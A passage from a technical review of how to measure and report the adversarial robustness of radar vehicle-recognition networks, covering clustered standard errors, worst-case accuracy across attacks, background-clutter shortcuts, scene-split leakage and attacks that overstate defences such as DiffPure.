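Each term compares a cluster's successes with the number expected at the average rate. The deviations of chips in a cluster largely cancel if the chips succeed and fail independently, which keeps the terms small, but they add up before being squared if the chips tend to succeed or fail together. Expanding the square gives the ordinary binomial variance plus the products of the deviations for all pairs of chips within a cluster, which is the form of the clustered standard error that Bowyer and colleagues test.

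In the invented class, each arc would have 12.9 successes at the average rate. The squared deviations from that number sum to 80.9, so the standard error is √80.9/112, or 8.0 points, compared with 3.8 from the binomial formula. When a figure covers several fixed classes, the tester should compare each cluster with its own class's success rate. Otherwise, lasting differences in difficulty between vehicles will count as chance variation.

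A cluster bootstrap reaches a similar answer by simulation:

1. List the K clusters, each with all its chips and their outcomes.
2. Draw K clusters at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. If the figure covers several classes, draw separately within each class.
3. Divide the successes in the drawn clusters by the chips in them, and store the result.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored results as the interval.

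Chips from the same cluster must stay together throughout. A bootstrap that draws chips individually removes the correlation between them and gives the same interval as if the images were independent.

Hong and colleagues apply their formula to a public dataset of smartphone sensor readings from 30 people performing six activities. They tested a small classifier on 25 of those people and asked whether its F1 score, averaged over the activities, exceeded a benchmark of 0.755. The score was 0.774. Treating every reading as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001, so the classifier seemed to exceed the benchmark easily. Treating each person as a cluster gave a standard error of 0.020 and a p-value of 0.18, which is no real evidence that it did. A fivefold difference in standard error corresponds to a design effect of about 25. With about 370 readings per person,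 an average correlation of less than 0.1 between readings from the same person is enough to produce it. When clusters are large, even weak correlation greatly increases the standard error, and the same would hold for a tester who treated all the images of an MSTAR vehicle as one cluster.

### How well the correction works in simulation

To check coverage, Hong and colleagues simulated 2,000 tests for each of many settings, with 100 to 300 observations per cluster. They gave each observation a hidden normal variable, correlated these variables within clusters and converted them into right and wrong answers. The hidden correlation was either the same for all pairs in a cluster or fell with distance, as it would along an arc. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained a true accuracy of 70% when the hidden correlation was 0.8 (between neighbours, where it fell with distance).

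| Clusters | Equal correlation, corrected | Equal correlation, uncorrected | Neighbour correlation, corrected | Neighbour correlation, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.6% | 21.7% | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 19.6% | 93.0% | 82.9% |
| 200 | 94.7% | 24.1% | 94.8% | 83.2% |

More data does not improve the uncorrected intervals, because the formula understates the error by the same factor at every sample size. A hidden correlation of 0.8 is less extreme than it sounds, because the reported standard errors imply that right-or-wrong outcomes correlated at only about 0.2 in the equal version. The cluster size of 200 accounts for the rest of the understatement.

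The correlation within a radar arc probably falls between the two versions. Neighbouring views agree most, but a shared background or a consistently weak side of the vehicle would link all the chips in an arc. When Hong and colleagues lowered the correlation between neighbours to 0.5, the uncorrected interval reached about 93% coverage, so ignoring the correlation does little harm if outcomes decorrelate within a degree or two. When every pair in the cluster had a correlation of 0.5, uncorrected coverage was about 40%.

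Plain accuracy is also one of the easier metrics to correct. The corrected interval for the F1 score contained the true value in fewer than half of the tests with 25 clusters, a positive class that made up 1% of the data, and an equal correlation of 0.8. A tester who reports F1 for a rarely seen vehicle needs many more clusters than one who reports accuracy.

### Too few clusters

The smallest number of clusters in these simulations was 25, but a QinetiQ class has only six or seven. The cluster-robust formula and the cluster bootstrap both estimate the spread between clusters from the observed clusters, and an estimate from seven values is very imprecise. In the invented class, the arc with six successes accounts for 58% of the sum of squares. If the aircraft had not flown that arc, the tester would have reported 87.5% with a standard error of 5.3 points, instead of 80.4% with a standard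 error of 8.0 points.

The standard error therefore tends to be too small when the estimate is too high. Even if arc scores were normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval from seven equal clusters would contain the true value only about 88% of the time. With 25 clusters, coverage would be 93%, close to what Hong and colleagues found.

The standard correction for a small number of clusters, K, is to multiply the variance by K/(K − 1) and replace 1.96 with the matching value from Student's t distribution, which is 2.45 for seven clusters. For the invented class, this gives a margin of ±21 points, which puts the upper limit above 100%. Computing the interval on the log-odds scale, ln(R/(1 − R)), keeps both limits between 0% and 100% and gives 52% to 94%.

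No statistical correction helps if the arcs missed the vehicle's weak side. Suppose the attack succeeds from one direction in ten and always fails from the others. Seven arcs in independent directions would all miss the weak one 48% of the time. In those cases, every arc would have a perfect score, and both methods would give a zero-width interval at 100%.

Pooling classes can help because nine classes with six or seven arcs each have 54 to 63 arcs in total, enough for a reasonable cluster-robust interval on the overall average. A tester can also estimate one value of ρ from all nine classes and use it to compute the design effect for each class. This assumes that outcomes are about equally correlated for a tank and a truck, which the tester can check only roughly.

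A Bayesian hierarchical model does this more flexibly. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues use, the model under test has an overall accuracy R, and each cluster t has its own success rate θₜ, which varies around R:

θₜ ~ Beta(dR, d(1 − R)), Sₜ ~ Binomial(mₜ, θₜ)

The parameter d sets how closely the clusters resemble one another, and the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + d), so ρ is 0.2 when d is 4 and 0.5 when d is 1. The analyst draws thousands of pairs of R and d from their prior distributions and weights each pair by the probability of the observed cluster totals under that pair. The analyst then redraws pairs in proportion to their weights and reads the interval for R from the percentiles of the redrawn R values.

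The interval from this approach accounts for uncertainty about ρ, whereas the design-effect formula treats ρ as known. The interval stays between 0% and 100% and keeps a sensible width even when every arc has a perfect score. An analyst can also extend the model to pool information about d across all classes.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated benchmarks with clustered questions, using the same four sizes as in their simulation of independent questions. The normal interval failed to reach its stated coverage with either ordinary or clustered standard errors. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals also failed, since both assume independence. Only the hierarchical model achieved the right coverage at all four sizes.

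That result favors the method somewhat, because the simulated data came from the same priors as the analysis. In further experiments with mismatched priors, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal formula's. The prior matters more for a tester with seven arcs. Bowyer and colleagues give d an exponential prior with mean 1, which puts only a 2% probability on ρ being below 0.2. An ATR tester who considers weak correlation plausible could start from a uniform prior on ρ instead, and should report the interval under both priors. If the two intervals differ a lot, the arcs contain too little information to outweigh the choice of prior.

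### Several attacks on one chip

Running more than one attack on the same images also creates repeats. Two attacks on 2,425 chips produce 4,850 attacked images, but these still show only 2,425 views, so the second attack does not make the sample larger.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FACTUAL*, trained a network on MSTAR to resist both PGD, with a limit of 8/255 and seven steps, and OTSA, with three simulated scatterers placed on the vehicle. They report a robust accuracy of 94.4% over all the attacked test images together and 89.6% under PGD alone, which is the figure they use in their abstract.

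If both attacks contributed the same number of images and PGD had the same settings in both experiments, accuracy under OTSA alone must have been about 99.2%, because the average of 89.6% and 99.2% is 94.4%. Wang and colleagues report 96.1% for clean and attacked images combined, which is consistent with that split, but the corresponding figure for their undefended network is not.

An attacker who can use either method will choose whichever works on the chip in question. The correct count therefore has one outcome per chip, the worst across the attacks:

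wᵢ = min(zᵢ under PGD, zᵢ under OTSA), R̂ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

PGD broke 10.4% of the chips and OTSA about 0.8%, but the published percentages do not show which chips failed under which attack. The worst-case figure, the share of chips that survived both attacks, is therefore between 88.8% (if the attacks broke entirely different chips) and 89.6% (if PGD also broke every chip that OTSA broke). That is about five points below the pooled figure.

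Pooling also makes the margin of error look smaller. Treating the 4,850 images as independent gives an interval of ±0.6 points around 94.4%. Using the 2,425 chips and a worst-case figure near 89% gives ±1.2 points, before any correction for neighbouring views. The pooled interval, 93.7% to 95.0%, lies well above the worst-case range.

Treating each chip as a cluster of two results would correct the width of the pooled interval but leave its centre at 94.4%. That figure is an average over attacks, so it measures how the model fares if the attacker picks a method at random, rather than its worst-case accuracy. Adding weak attacks raises the average, and a third attack that never succeeded would have lifted it to about 96%. The worst-case figure can only fall or stay the same as testers add attacks.

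Testers who want to treat pixel changes and physical scatterers as separate threat models can report two robust accuracies, each out of 2,425 chips, as Wang and colleagues in effect do for PGD. Repeated runs of one attack from different random starting points also count as one outcome per chip.

Shifted or cropped copies of a test chip are also repeats. Wang and colleagues cut their training chips into 27,000 patches but left the test set at 2,425 images, so cropping did not inflate the test count. Language-model testers face the same issue when they build several questions on one text. In *ATLAS*, a benchmark for long documents, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a cluster correction where test items share a base text.

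A tester with both kinds of repetition should first reduce each chip's attack results to one worst-case outcome, then group the chips by arc or sector. The order matters because the worst-case outcomes can have a different ρ from the outcomes under either attack alone.

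## What one campaign and one vehicle per class cannot show

Grouping chips by arc or sector corrects for repetition within a test set, but it does not measure how well the model would perform against a different T72, parked on other ground and imaged on another day. This wider uncertainty has several sources, and an analyst can give each its own term.

Take one chip and write its outcome z (1 or 0) as the overall robust accuracy R plus four deviations:

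z = R + campaign + vehicle + arc + image

The campaign deviation is the amount by which this campaign is easier or harder than the average campaign. The vehicle deviation compares this tank with others of its type, and the arc deviation compares this range of viewing angles with the rest of the circle. The image deviation is whatever remains. If the deviations are independent and the test is balanced, averaging over all chips gives

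Var(R̂) = σ²_C / N_C + σ²_V / N_V + σ²_A / N_A + σ²_I / n

where N_C, N_V and N_A are the numbers of campaigns, vehicles and arcs in the whole test, and n is the number of chips. The four variances add up to R(1 − R), the variance of a single outcome. Each term shrinks only as its own count grows.

The table applies the formula to a test like Attn-CNN's, with 75.7% robust accuracy on 2,425 chips. The standard deviations are illustrative, and the one for arcs corresponds to ρ = 0.2.

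| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Number in the test | Term in the variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 5 points | 1 | 0.00250 | 71% |
| Vehicle | 8 points | 10 | 0.00064 | 18% |
| Arc (30° sector) | 19 points | 120 | 0.00031 | 9% |
| Single image | 37 points | 2,425 | 0.00006 | 2% |

The 95% interval is ±11.6 points, compared with ±1.7 from the binomial formula. Collecting ten times as many chips from the same arcs would narrow the interval only to ±11.5. Spreading the original 2,425 chips over five campaigns, with the same ten vehicles in each, would narrow it to ±7.6. With one campaign, the effective sample size cannot exceed R(1 − R)/σ²_C, about 74 independent images here, however many chips are collected.

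A tester with one campaign cannot estimate σ_C from the data, because that requires comparing the scores of several campaigns. If the campaign was 5 points easier than average, scores are higher for every vehicle and arc in it, and the differences between chips look the same as they would in a hard campaign. A bootstrap does not help, because resampling one campaign returns that same campaign every time.

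Vehicles raise the same difficulty when a class has only one serial number. If the D7 bulldozer scores badly, a tester cannot tell from the chips whether bulldozers in general are hard to protect or only this one is. For the average over all ten classes, the tester can still get a cautious estimate of the uncertainty by attributing the whole spread between class scores to individual vehicles. That spread also includes real differences between types, so on average it overstates σ_V.

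### The ground around the vehicle

The 5 points assumed for campaigns may be far too low. Most of the evidence concerns clutter, the radar return from the ground around the vehicle, and all of it is based on clean accuracy.

Schumacher and Rosenbach compared classification results on MSTAR with results on the QinetiQ set in 2004, and Schumacher followed up with Schiller in 2005. As Shaya (2026) recounts in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, they showed that several ATR methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter shared by the training and test chips. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

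Background clutter helps a network classify vehicles because it differs between classes. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) attributes this difference to the data collection, in which all the images of one vehicle type often share a background. The sites were all flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of vegetation change the radar echo. A network can therefore learn to associate a certain kind of grass with a certain vehicle.

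To measure how much class information the background holds, Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network, on MSTAR chips with the vehicle removed. Shaya set the central 96 × 96 pixels of every training and test chip to zero, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle in 73.3% of test chips, averaged over three seeds, where guessing would give 10%. It reached 99.1% with whole chips and 98.5% with only the central 64 × 64 pixels.

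So a network can score fairly high from the ground alone and very high from the vehicle alone, but we can't tell from either result which it uses when it sees both. Belloni and colleagues, whose work Shaya summarises, tested this by altering the chips given to a network already trained on whole ones. Removing the clutter cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, and masking the vehicle cut it to 27%. Some of that loss may have occurred because masked chips look unnatural. Geng and colleagues swapped in other clutter, which keeps the chip looking more natural, and accuracy fell to 50–60%.

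In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the vehicle, radar shadow and clutter in each image chip contributed to a network's score for the correct class. They replaced the regions with noise in every combination and averaged how much each region added to the score. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share and also the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so its accuracy alone could not have shown that it depended most on clutter.

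Part of the ground clutter's contribution to classification comes from the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, which follows the same pattern across classes in the training and test sets. Randomising this ratio reduced that contribution, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

### Moving to a new scene

A network that uses the ground to classify vehicles should lose accuracy when the ground changes. MSTAR is poorly suited to testing this because most of its public images come from one location. ATRNet-STAR has 40 civilian vehicle types and covers five scenes. Its official scene split uses the two simple scenes (sandstone and bare soil) for training and the other three (a city, a factory and woodland) for testing. Shaya ran ConvNeXt-Small on this split with three seeds, using 19,584 chips for training and validation and 77,791 for testing. The mask was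 an 80-pixel square centred on the vehicle.

| What the network sees | Accuracy on held-out chips from the training scenes | Accuracy on the new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Position of the mask only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

The last row checks whether the placement of the vehicle gives its class away, and it does so only slightly (guessing gives 2.5%).

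The 96.8% accuracy was measured on about 1,960 held-out chips, so the binomial formula gives an interval of roughly 96.0% to 97.6%. Accuracy on the new scenes is more than 70 points lower. Hiding the background raised accuracy on those scenes by 8 points, so the background had become misleading. But the background cue explains only a small part of the fall, since the vehicle-only network also dropped by 64 points. That network's square still included some nearby ground, because the typical vehicle fills a box of about 45 × 45 pixels.

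These numbers do not give a value for σ_C. The split goes from easy scenes to difficult ones, where buildings and trees hide parts of the vehicle or add echoes of their own, so accuracy might fall less at a typical new site. The 96.8% is also slightly inflated, because Shaya used the same held-out chips to decide when to stop training. However, all five scenes come from one programme of flights, and accuracy could fall further in a separate campaign, where the radar and the processing could change as well.

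A comparison between the city and the factory is closer to what σ_C describes, because both scenes are difficult and contain all 40 types. Liu and colleagues report that their ConvNeXt scored 17.9% in the city and 14.4% in the factory. With more than 30,000 chips in each scene, the binomial standard error of that 3.5-point difference is below 0.3 points. But the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the model. HDANet, a network that also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, scored 33.7% in the city and 34.3% in the factory, and the transformer network ViT scored 11.6% and 15.3%.

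A campaign also fixes the radar's depression angle, which is how steeply it points down. The usual MSTAR test angle is only 2° from the training angle. On ATRNet-STAR, Shaya always trained on 230 chips per class but varied the depression angles they came from. Accuracy was 71–89% at the training angles, and averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away.

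### Robust accuracy at a new site

No published study seems to have attacked an ATR model on chips from a scene or campaign outside its training data. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of images.

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks adversarially on images from several sources and attacked them on images from a source left out of training. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with an L∞ limit of 2/255, a quarter of Attn-CNN's. The table gives averages for networks trained with PGD.

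| Images | Clean, familiar sources | Clean, new source | Robust, familiar sources | Robust, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (TerraIncognita) | 71.6% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| Tissue samples (CAMELYON17) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

The tissue samples come from four hospitals, with a fifth held out for testing. At the new hospital, clean accuracy fell by only 4 points, while robust accuracy fell by 22. A tester who checked only clean accuracy there would have concluded that the model generalised well. The standard deviation of robust accuracy between training runs also rose from 1.8 to 4.5 points. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that robustness does carry over to new sources. This is correct in comparison with networks trained without attacks, whose robust accuracy was close to zero everywhere.

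Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust models on changed versions of two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The changes included new images from other sources, as well as fog, blur and noise. Under L∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 and 27 for ImageNet. Subtracting these drops from an MSTAR figure would be unjustified, because a new radar campaign changes the images in different ways than a new photograph collection does. However, the wildlife, hospital and photograph results all suggest that a standard deviation of 5 points is too small.

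Whether adversarial training helps or hurts here is unsettled. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their clean accuracy than ordinary networks did on ObjectNet, a photograph set that breaks the usual link between objects and their backgrounds. They had no such extra loss on blurred or noisy images that kept the link. This is a concern for MSTAR, where vehicle and ground are strongly linked. However, Camus and colleagues found adversarial training useful for a different shift, from simulated radar chips to measured ones.

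### Leakage from random splits

Testing a model on data from a new campaign can show whether it learned features specific to the old one. A random split hides this because it places near-copies of the test chips in the training set. Researchers call this leakage, and it biases the accuracy estimate. Widening the interval around a biased estimate does not correct the bias, because the interval is still centred on the wrong value.

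In the random 3:1 split of MSTAR used in *SRAW-Attack*, about 94% of test chips have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Each chip has one neighbour on either side in azimuth at the same depression angle, usually less than 2° away. A given neighbour lands in the test set with probability 1/4, so both do with probability 1/16. *SRAW-Attack* reports clean accuracies of 96% to 99.7% for its eight networks on this split.

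Neighbouring views are less of a concern in the random 7:3 split of ATRNet-STAR, because they are further apart in azimuth, at 5° in the city and 30° elsewhere. But the four polarisations of each view count as four chips. If the split assigns each chip separately, about 97% of test chips (1 − 0.3³) have at least one other polarisation of the same view in the training set, so the network has trained on the same vehicle in the same place from the same angle.

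Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how much such a companion raises test scores. They trained networks on one polarisation and tested them on the other three, so nearly every test chip had its companion in the training set. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 84.6%, compared with 19.5% on the scene split.

Leakage may inflate robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Adversarial training on an image directly improves the model's robustness on near-copies of that image in the test set. Clean accuracy on MSTAR is also already close to 100%, so it has much less room to rise than a robust accuracy of 75%. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect. In an attack paper, the bias would understate the attack's strength, because the model would resist it better than it should.

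### Can one campaign still rank methods?

Many researchers would accept all this and reply that they only want to know which method is better. A difficult campaign pulls every model down, so its deviation cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If r is the correlation between two models' campaign deviations, and both deviations have variance σ²_C, the campaign term in the variance of their difference is

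2σ²_C(1 − r) / N_C

which vanishes when r is 1.

Work on photographs supports this reply. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that for several natural changes of data, accuracy on the new images rises linearly with accuracy on the old ones across a wide range of models. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, shows a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on variants of it. The 706 models of *OODRobustBench* mostly follow a linear trend too. However, one well-ranked defence lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9. *Accuracy on the Line* also includes changes that follow no linear trend.

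Two networks that score almost the same on familiar radar scenes can differ by several points when the scene changes. On the random split of ATRNet-STAR, SARATR-X leads ConvNeXt by 0.4 points in the results of Liu and colleagues and by 0.5 in those of Shaya. On the scene split, Liu and colleagues have SARATR-X ahead by 3 points (19.5% to 16.5%), but Shaya has ConvNeXt ahead by 6 (22.8% to 16.8%). Shaya's results varied by less than a point between seeds, so chance in training does not explain the 6-point gap. The two studies trained the networks differently, and Shaya concludes that the order under a scene change depends on the training recipe.

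Liu and colleagues ran ten networks on both splits, which gives stronger evidence than a single pair. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Two of the ten networks use the phase of the radar signal as well as its strength, and leaving them out raises the correlation to 0.40. HDANet rose from fifth place to first, and ConvNeXt fell from second to seventh. The order can also change between two of the new scenes, with ConvNeXt ahead of ViT in the city and behind it in the factory.

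Rankings held up much better under other changes. When Liu and colleagues trained on one radar band and tested on another, the eight networks that use only signal strength kept the same order as on the random split. But when they trained on a sixth of the full circle of viewing angles and tested on the rest, ViT went from last of the ten networks to first.

These are again clean accuracies, and they come from only ten networks. They suggest that a ranking from one campaign is decent evidence of the ranking in another radar band, but poor evidence of the ranking on different ground or from a different viewing direction. Anyone recommending a defence for use elsewhere would need to show that the ranking holds in at least one other scene.

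### Better splits, controls and claims

The easiest way to reduce leakage is to split the data by group, keeping all polarisations and neighbouring views of a vehicle together in either the training or the test set. This removes most of the leakage without new data collection, but the score still measures accuracy only on the vehicles and ground used in training.

Holding out whole serial numbers goes further, because the model is then tested on vehicles that were not in its training data. The usual ten-class MSTAR test does not do this, but the wider release allows it for two types. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) describes a test with two other configurations of the BMP2 and five of the T72, after training on four vehicle types. If these are seven separate vehicles, a tester can compare their scores within each type and estimate σ_V, but only with five degrees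 of freedom. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The test does not reduce the uncertainty for the other eight types, and any two vehicles from one campaign may still have been imaged on the same ground.

Holding out a scene tests dependence on the ground, while holding out a campaign tests the combined effect of everything that changed between the two collections. With two campaigns, the between-campaign standard deviation σ_C can in principle be estimated, but the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 instead of 1.96, so it is better to report the two scores separately than to pool them. A large gap between the scores is informative even when the interval is too wide to be useful.

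The held-out condition should be missing from the training data for every class. Shaya found that gaps for only some classes do extra harm. When no vehicle type had training chips within 45° of the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When 30 of the 40 types did have chips at the test angle, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned 89.5% of their chips to one of the 30. It had apparently learned to associate the appearance of vehicles at that angle with the types it had seen there. The same problem could arise if a developer adds a second campaign that covers only half the vehicle types.

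The background-only and target-only controls are still possible when there is no second scene. They take two extra training runs, and Shaya recommends reporting both results, along with the size of the mask, next to any accuracy figure. The controls can also reveal differences between models with the same accuracy. ConvNeXt and SARATR-X both reach 99.1% on MSTAR, but SARATR-X scores 79.2% on the background alone and ConvNeXt scores 73.3%. A high background-only score shows that the test set offers a shortcut, which is a reason to distrust the accuracy figure outside that test set, but it does not measure how far accuracy would fall.

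For robust accuracy, a tester can use the same mask to restrict PGD to the pixels outside the vehicle. If this makes the model misclassify nearly as many chips as the full attack does, its decisions depend heavily on the ground.

The last remedy is to claim less, which requires no new data. For Attn-CNN, an author could add two sentences after stating the robust accuracy and its threat model: "The 95% interval, 71.9% to 79.5%, allows for correlation within 30° sectors of viewing angle (assumed ρ of 0.2). It does not cover other vehicles of these types, other sites or other radars."

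## Adding the error that comes from the attack

All the intervals so far treat the recorded outcomes as correct. The failures are correct, because the altered chip shows that the model can be fooled, but some successes are recorded only because PGD missed a harmful alteration. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and how far it lies above the true value depends on how often the attack misses such alterations.

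Call a chip breakable if at least one allowed alteration leads to a wrong class, and let s be the share of breakable chips that the attack does break. As the number of chips grows, the measured figure settles at

R + (1 − R)(1 − s)

instead of at the true value R. If R is 60% and the attack breaks 80% of the breakable chips, the figure settles at 68%. With 100 independent chips, the normal 95% interval has a margin of about ±9 points and still contains 60% in roughly six tests out of ten. With 2,425 chips, the margin is ±1.9 points and the interval almost never contains 60%. More chips therefore make the interval more misleading. Its upper limit is still a valid upper limit for R, but its lower limit applies only to accuracy under that particular attack.

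### Published defences under stronger attacks

In 2020 Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and Square Attack tries random changes using only the model's outputs. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. At 50% accuracy, sampling error exceeds 10 points only in tests with fewer than about 100 independent images.

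AutoAttack became the standard, but it also misses some harmful alterations. Talluri cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A common cause of such misses is gradient masking. The defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the harmful alterations, so PGD moves the pixels in unhelpful directions and fails, and the model looks robust.

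*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes adversarial training as the only defence, apart from those with mathematical guarantees, that later attacks had not circumvented. Attn-CNN was adversarially trained, so its 75.71% robust accuracy is probably less inflated than the worst published cases. However, that figure comes from a single 20-step PGD attack with one starting point, which does not show how much a stronger attack would lower it. Adversarial training can also mask gradients, as Talluri reports for TRADES, a popular version, at some training settings.

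### Scatterers added to radar chips

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack on MSTAR networks that adds one to three artificial scatterers to each chip. Each scatterer imitates the echo of a simple shape, such as a metal corner, and has seven parameters, including its strength, position, length and orientation. The attack starts from 100 random sets of parameters and adjusts them for up to 90 steps to raise the model's loss.

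One side experiment shows how much the starting point of the search can change measured accuracy. An attack on an undefended network, AConvNet, used one scatterer, 50 starts and 50 steps on 100 chips. Accuracy was 81% when the search began with scatterers in the background, 68% when it began anywhere in the image, and 52% when it began on the vehicle or its shadow. The limits on the scatterer were the same each time, so a tester who started in the background would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 29 points on those chips. With 100 starts and 90 steps on 1,000 chips, accuracy was 39.6%.

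Peng and colleagues also trained AConvNet on chips attacked with PGD at an L∞ limit of 4/255, and separately on chips with added scatterers.

| Training | No attack | PGD | 1 scatterer | 2 scatterers | 3 scatterers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 41.9% | 39.6% | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| With PGD | 96.5% | 86.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% | 10.9% |
| With scatterers | 97.4% | 13.4% | 80.8% | 62.5% | 46.3% |

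On 1,000 independent chips, an accuracy of 86.5% under PGD has a margin of about ±2 points, yet one added scatterer cuts the same network's accuracy to 39.3%. PGD training gave almost no protection against scatterers, and scatterer training made the network weaker against PGD. A scatterer can change some pixels by far more than the PGD limit of 4/255, so it belongs to a different threat model, and the gap is not a bias of the kind in the formula above. The 86.5% figure may be close to the true accuracy within the PGD limit, but it is not evidence of resistance to physical changes.

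The 1,000 chips were also not a random sample, because Peng and colleagues kept only chips that eight undefended networks all classified correctly. The least accurate of these networks misclassified 3.7% of the test set, so the filter removed at least that share, probably including many of the chips that are easiest to attack.

The success of a later simulated physical attack depended heavily on what the attacker knew. In *SAIPAS* (2025), the attack fooled the target model on 99.2% of images when the attacker knew the viewing angles exactly, but on only 37.0% when the attacker had prepared it from views 90° apart. Robust accuracy was therefore at most 0.8% in the first case and at most 63% in the second. A tester who reports the higher figure has to state that the attacker did not know the radar's viewing direction.

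### A defence tested on 512 images

Computing time often limits how many images a tester can attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes before an ordinary classifier labels the image. Purifying one small photograph from CIFAR-10 took about 10.6 seconds, 190 times as long as classification alone, and an attack must repeat this many times. Nie, Guo and colleagues therefore attacked a random 512 of the 10,000 test images.

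Under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, more than 5 points above the best comparable method. The standard error from sampling 512 images is √(0.706 × 0.294 / 512) = 0.020, which gives a 95% margin of ±3.9 points. The paper's table shows ±0.39 points, which is too small to include this sampling error.

Nie and colleagues checked the subset by attacking 11 other CIFAR-10 models on the same 512 images and comparing the results with published figures for the full test set. The differences reached 3 points, which is consistent with the calculated margin. Ten of the 11 models scored higher on the subset, and the average across all 11 was 1.2 points higher, so the subset was probably slightly easier than the full set.

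The attack caused a much larger error. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, also used 512 images and measured 46.84%, about 24 points lower. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 points, even if the two teams had drawn entirely different images. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports almost the same figure, 46.88%, from a different attack. If Nie and colleagues had run their original attack on all 10,000 images, they would have reported about 70% with a margin of ±0.9 points, and readers would have had more confidence in a figure that was still far too high.

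The main fault was how the attack computed gradients. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. The accuracy of that gradient depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead replaced the denoising process with one short enough to differentiate directly. Under PGD, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with direct gradients.

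They also compared direct gradients with BPDA, a common shortcut that replaces the difficult part of a defence with a simple stand-in when computing the gradient.

| Defence | Accuracy with BPDA | Accuracy with direct gradients | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% | 34.6 |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% | 51.5 |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% | 33.4 |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% | 47.2 |

The drops differ by up to 18 points, so a reader cannot correct a published figure by subtracting a standard amount for a weak attack. Even the lower figures may be too high. *ADBM* (2024) describes existing attacks on DiffPure as still insufficient and uses full gradients with more steps and random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), using exact gradients, also reports that DiffPure and GDMP are weaker than first claimed. Talluri reports that Kassis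 and colleagues found in 2025 that the robustness of this type of defence collapses once the gradients and the sampling of the randomness are correct.

### Checking that the attack is strong enough

The simplest check is to give the attack more steps and more random starting points until accuracy stops falling. For a randomised defence, the tester also averages the gradient over more random draws. Peng and colleagues chose 90 steps because the success rate had levelled off by then, but it can also level off because the gradients are wrong. Nie and colleagues found that the accuracy of their defence, DiffPure, under the L∞ attack stopped falling after five random draws per step, and they used 20. They also saw almost no change when they made the solver ten times finer. DiffPure still lost about 24 percentage points of accuracy despite passing both checks.

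The next check is to use attacks that work differently. Zimmermann and colleagues report that a defence by Mustafa and colleagues kept 32.3% accuracy under its original PGD attack, 8.2% under a self-tuning PGD variant, and 0.7% under FAB. A black-box attack such as Square needs no gradients, so if it breaks images that PGD cannot, PGD probably failed because its gradients were poor. If Square does no better than PGD, that is only weak evidence that the gradients are sound. DiffPure kept 85.4% under Square, and Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that their gradient attack was sound. AutoAttack, the standard collection, is not always the strongest choice either. With direct gradients, Lee and Kim measured 63.6% for DiffPure under AutoAttack but 46.8% under PGD averaged over random draws.

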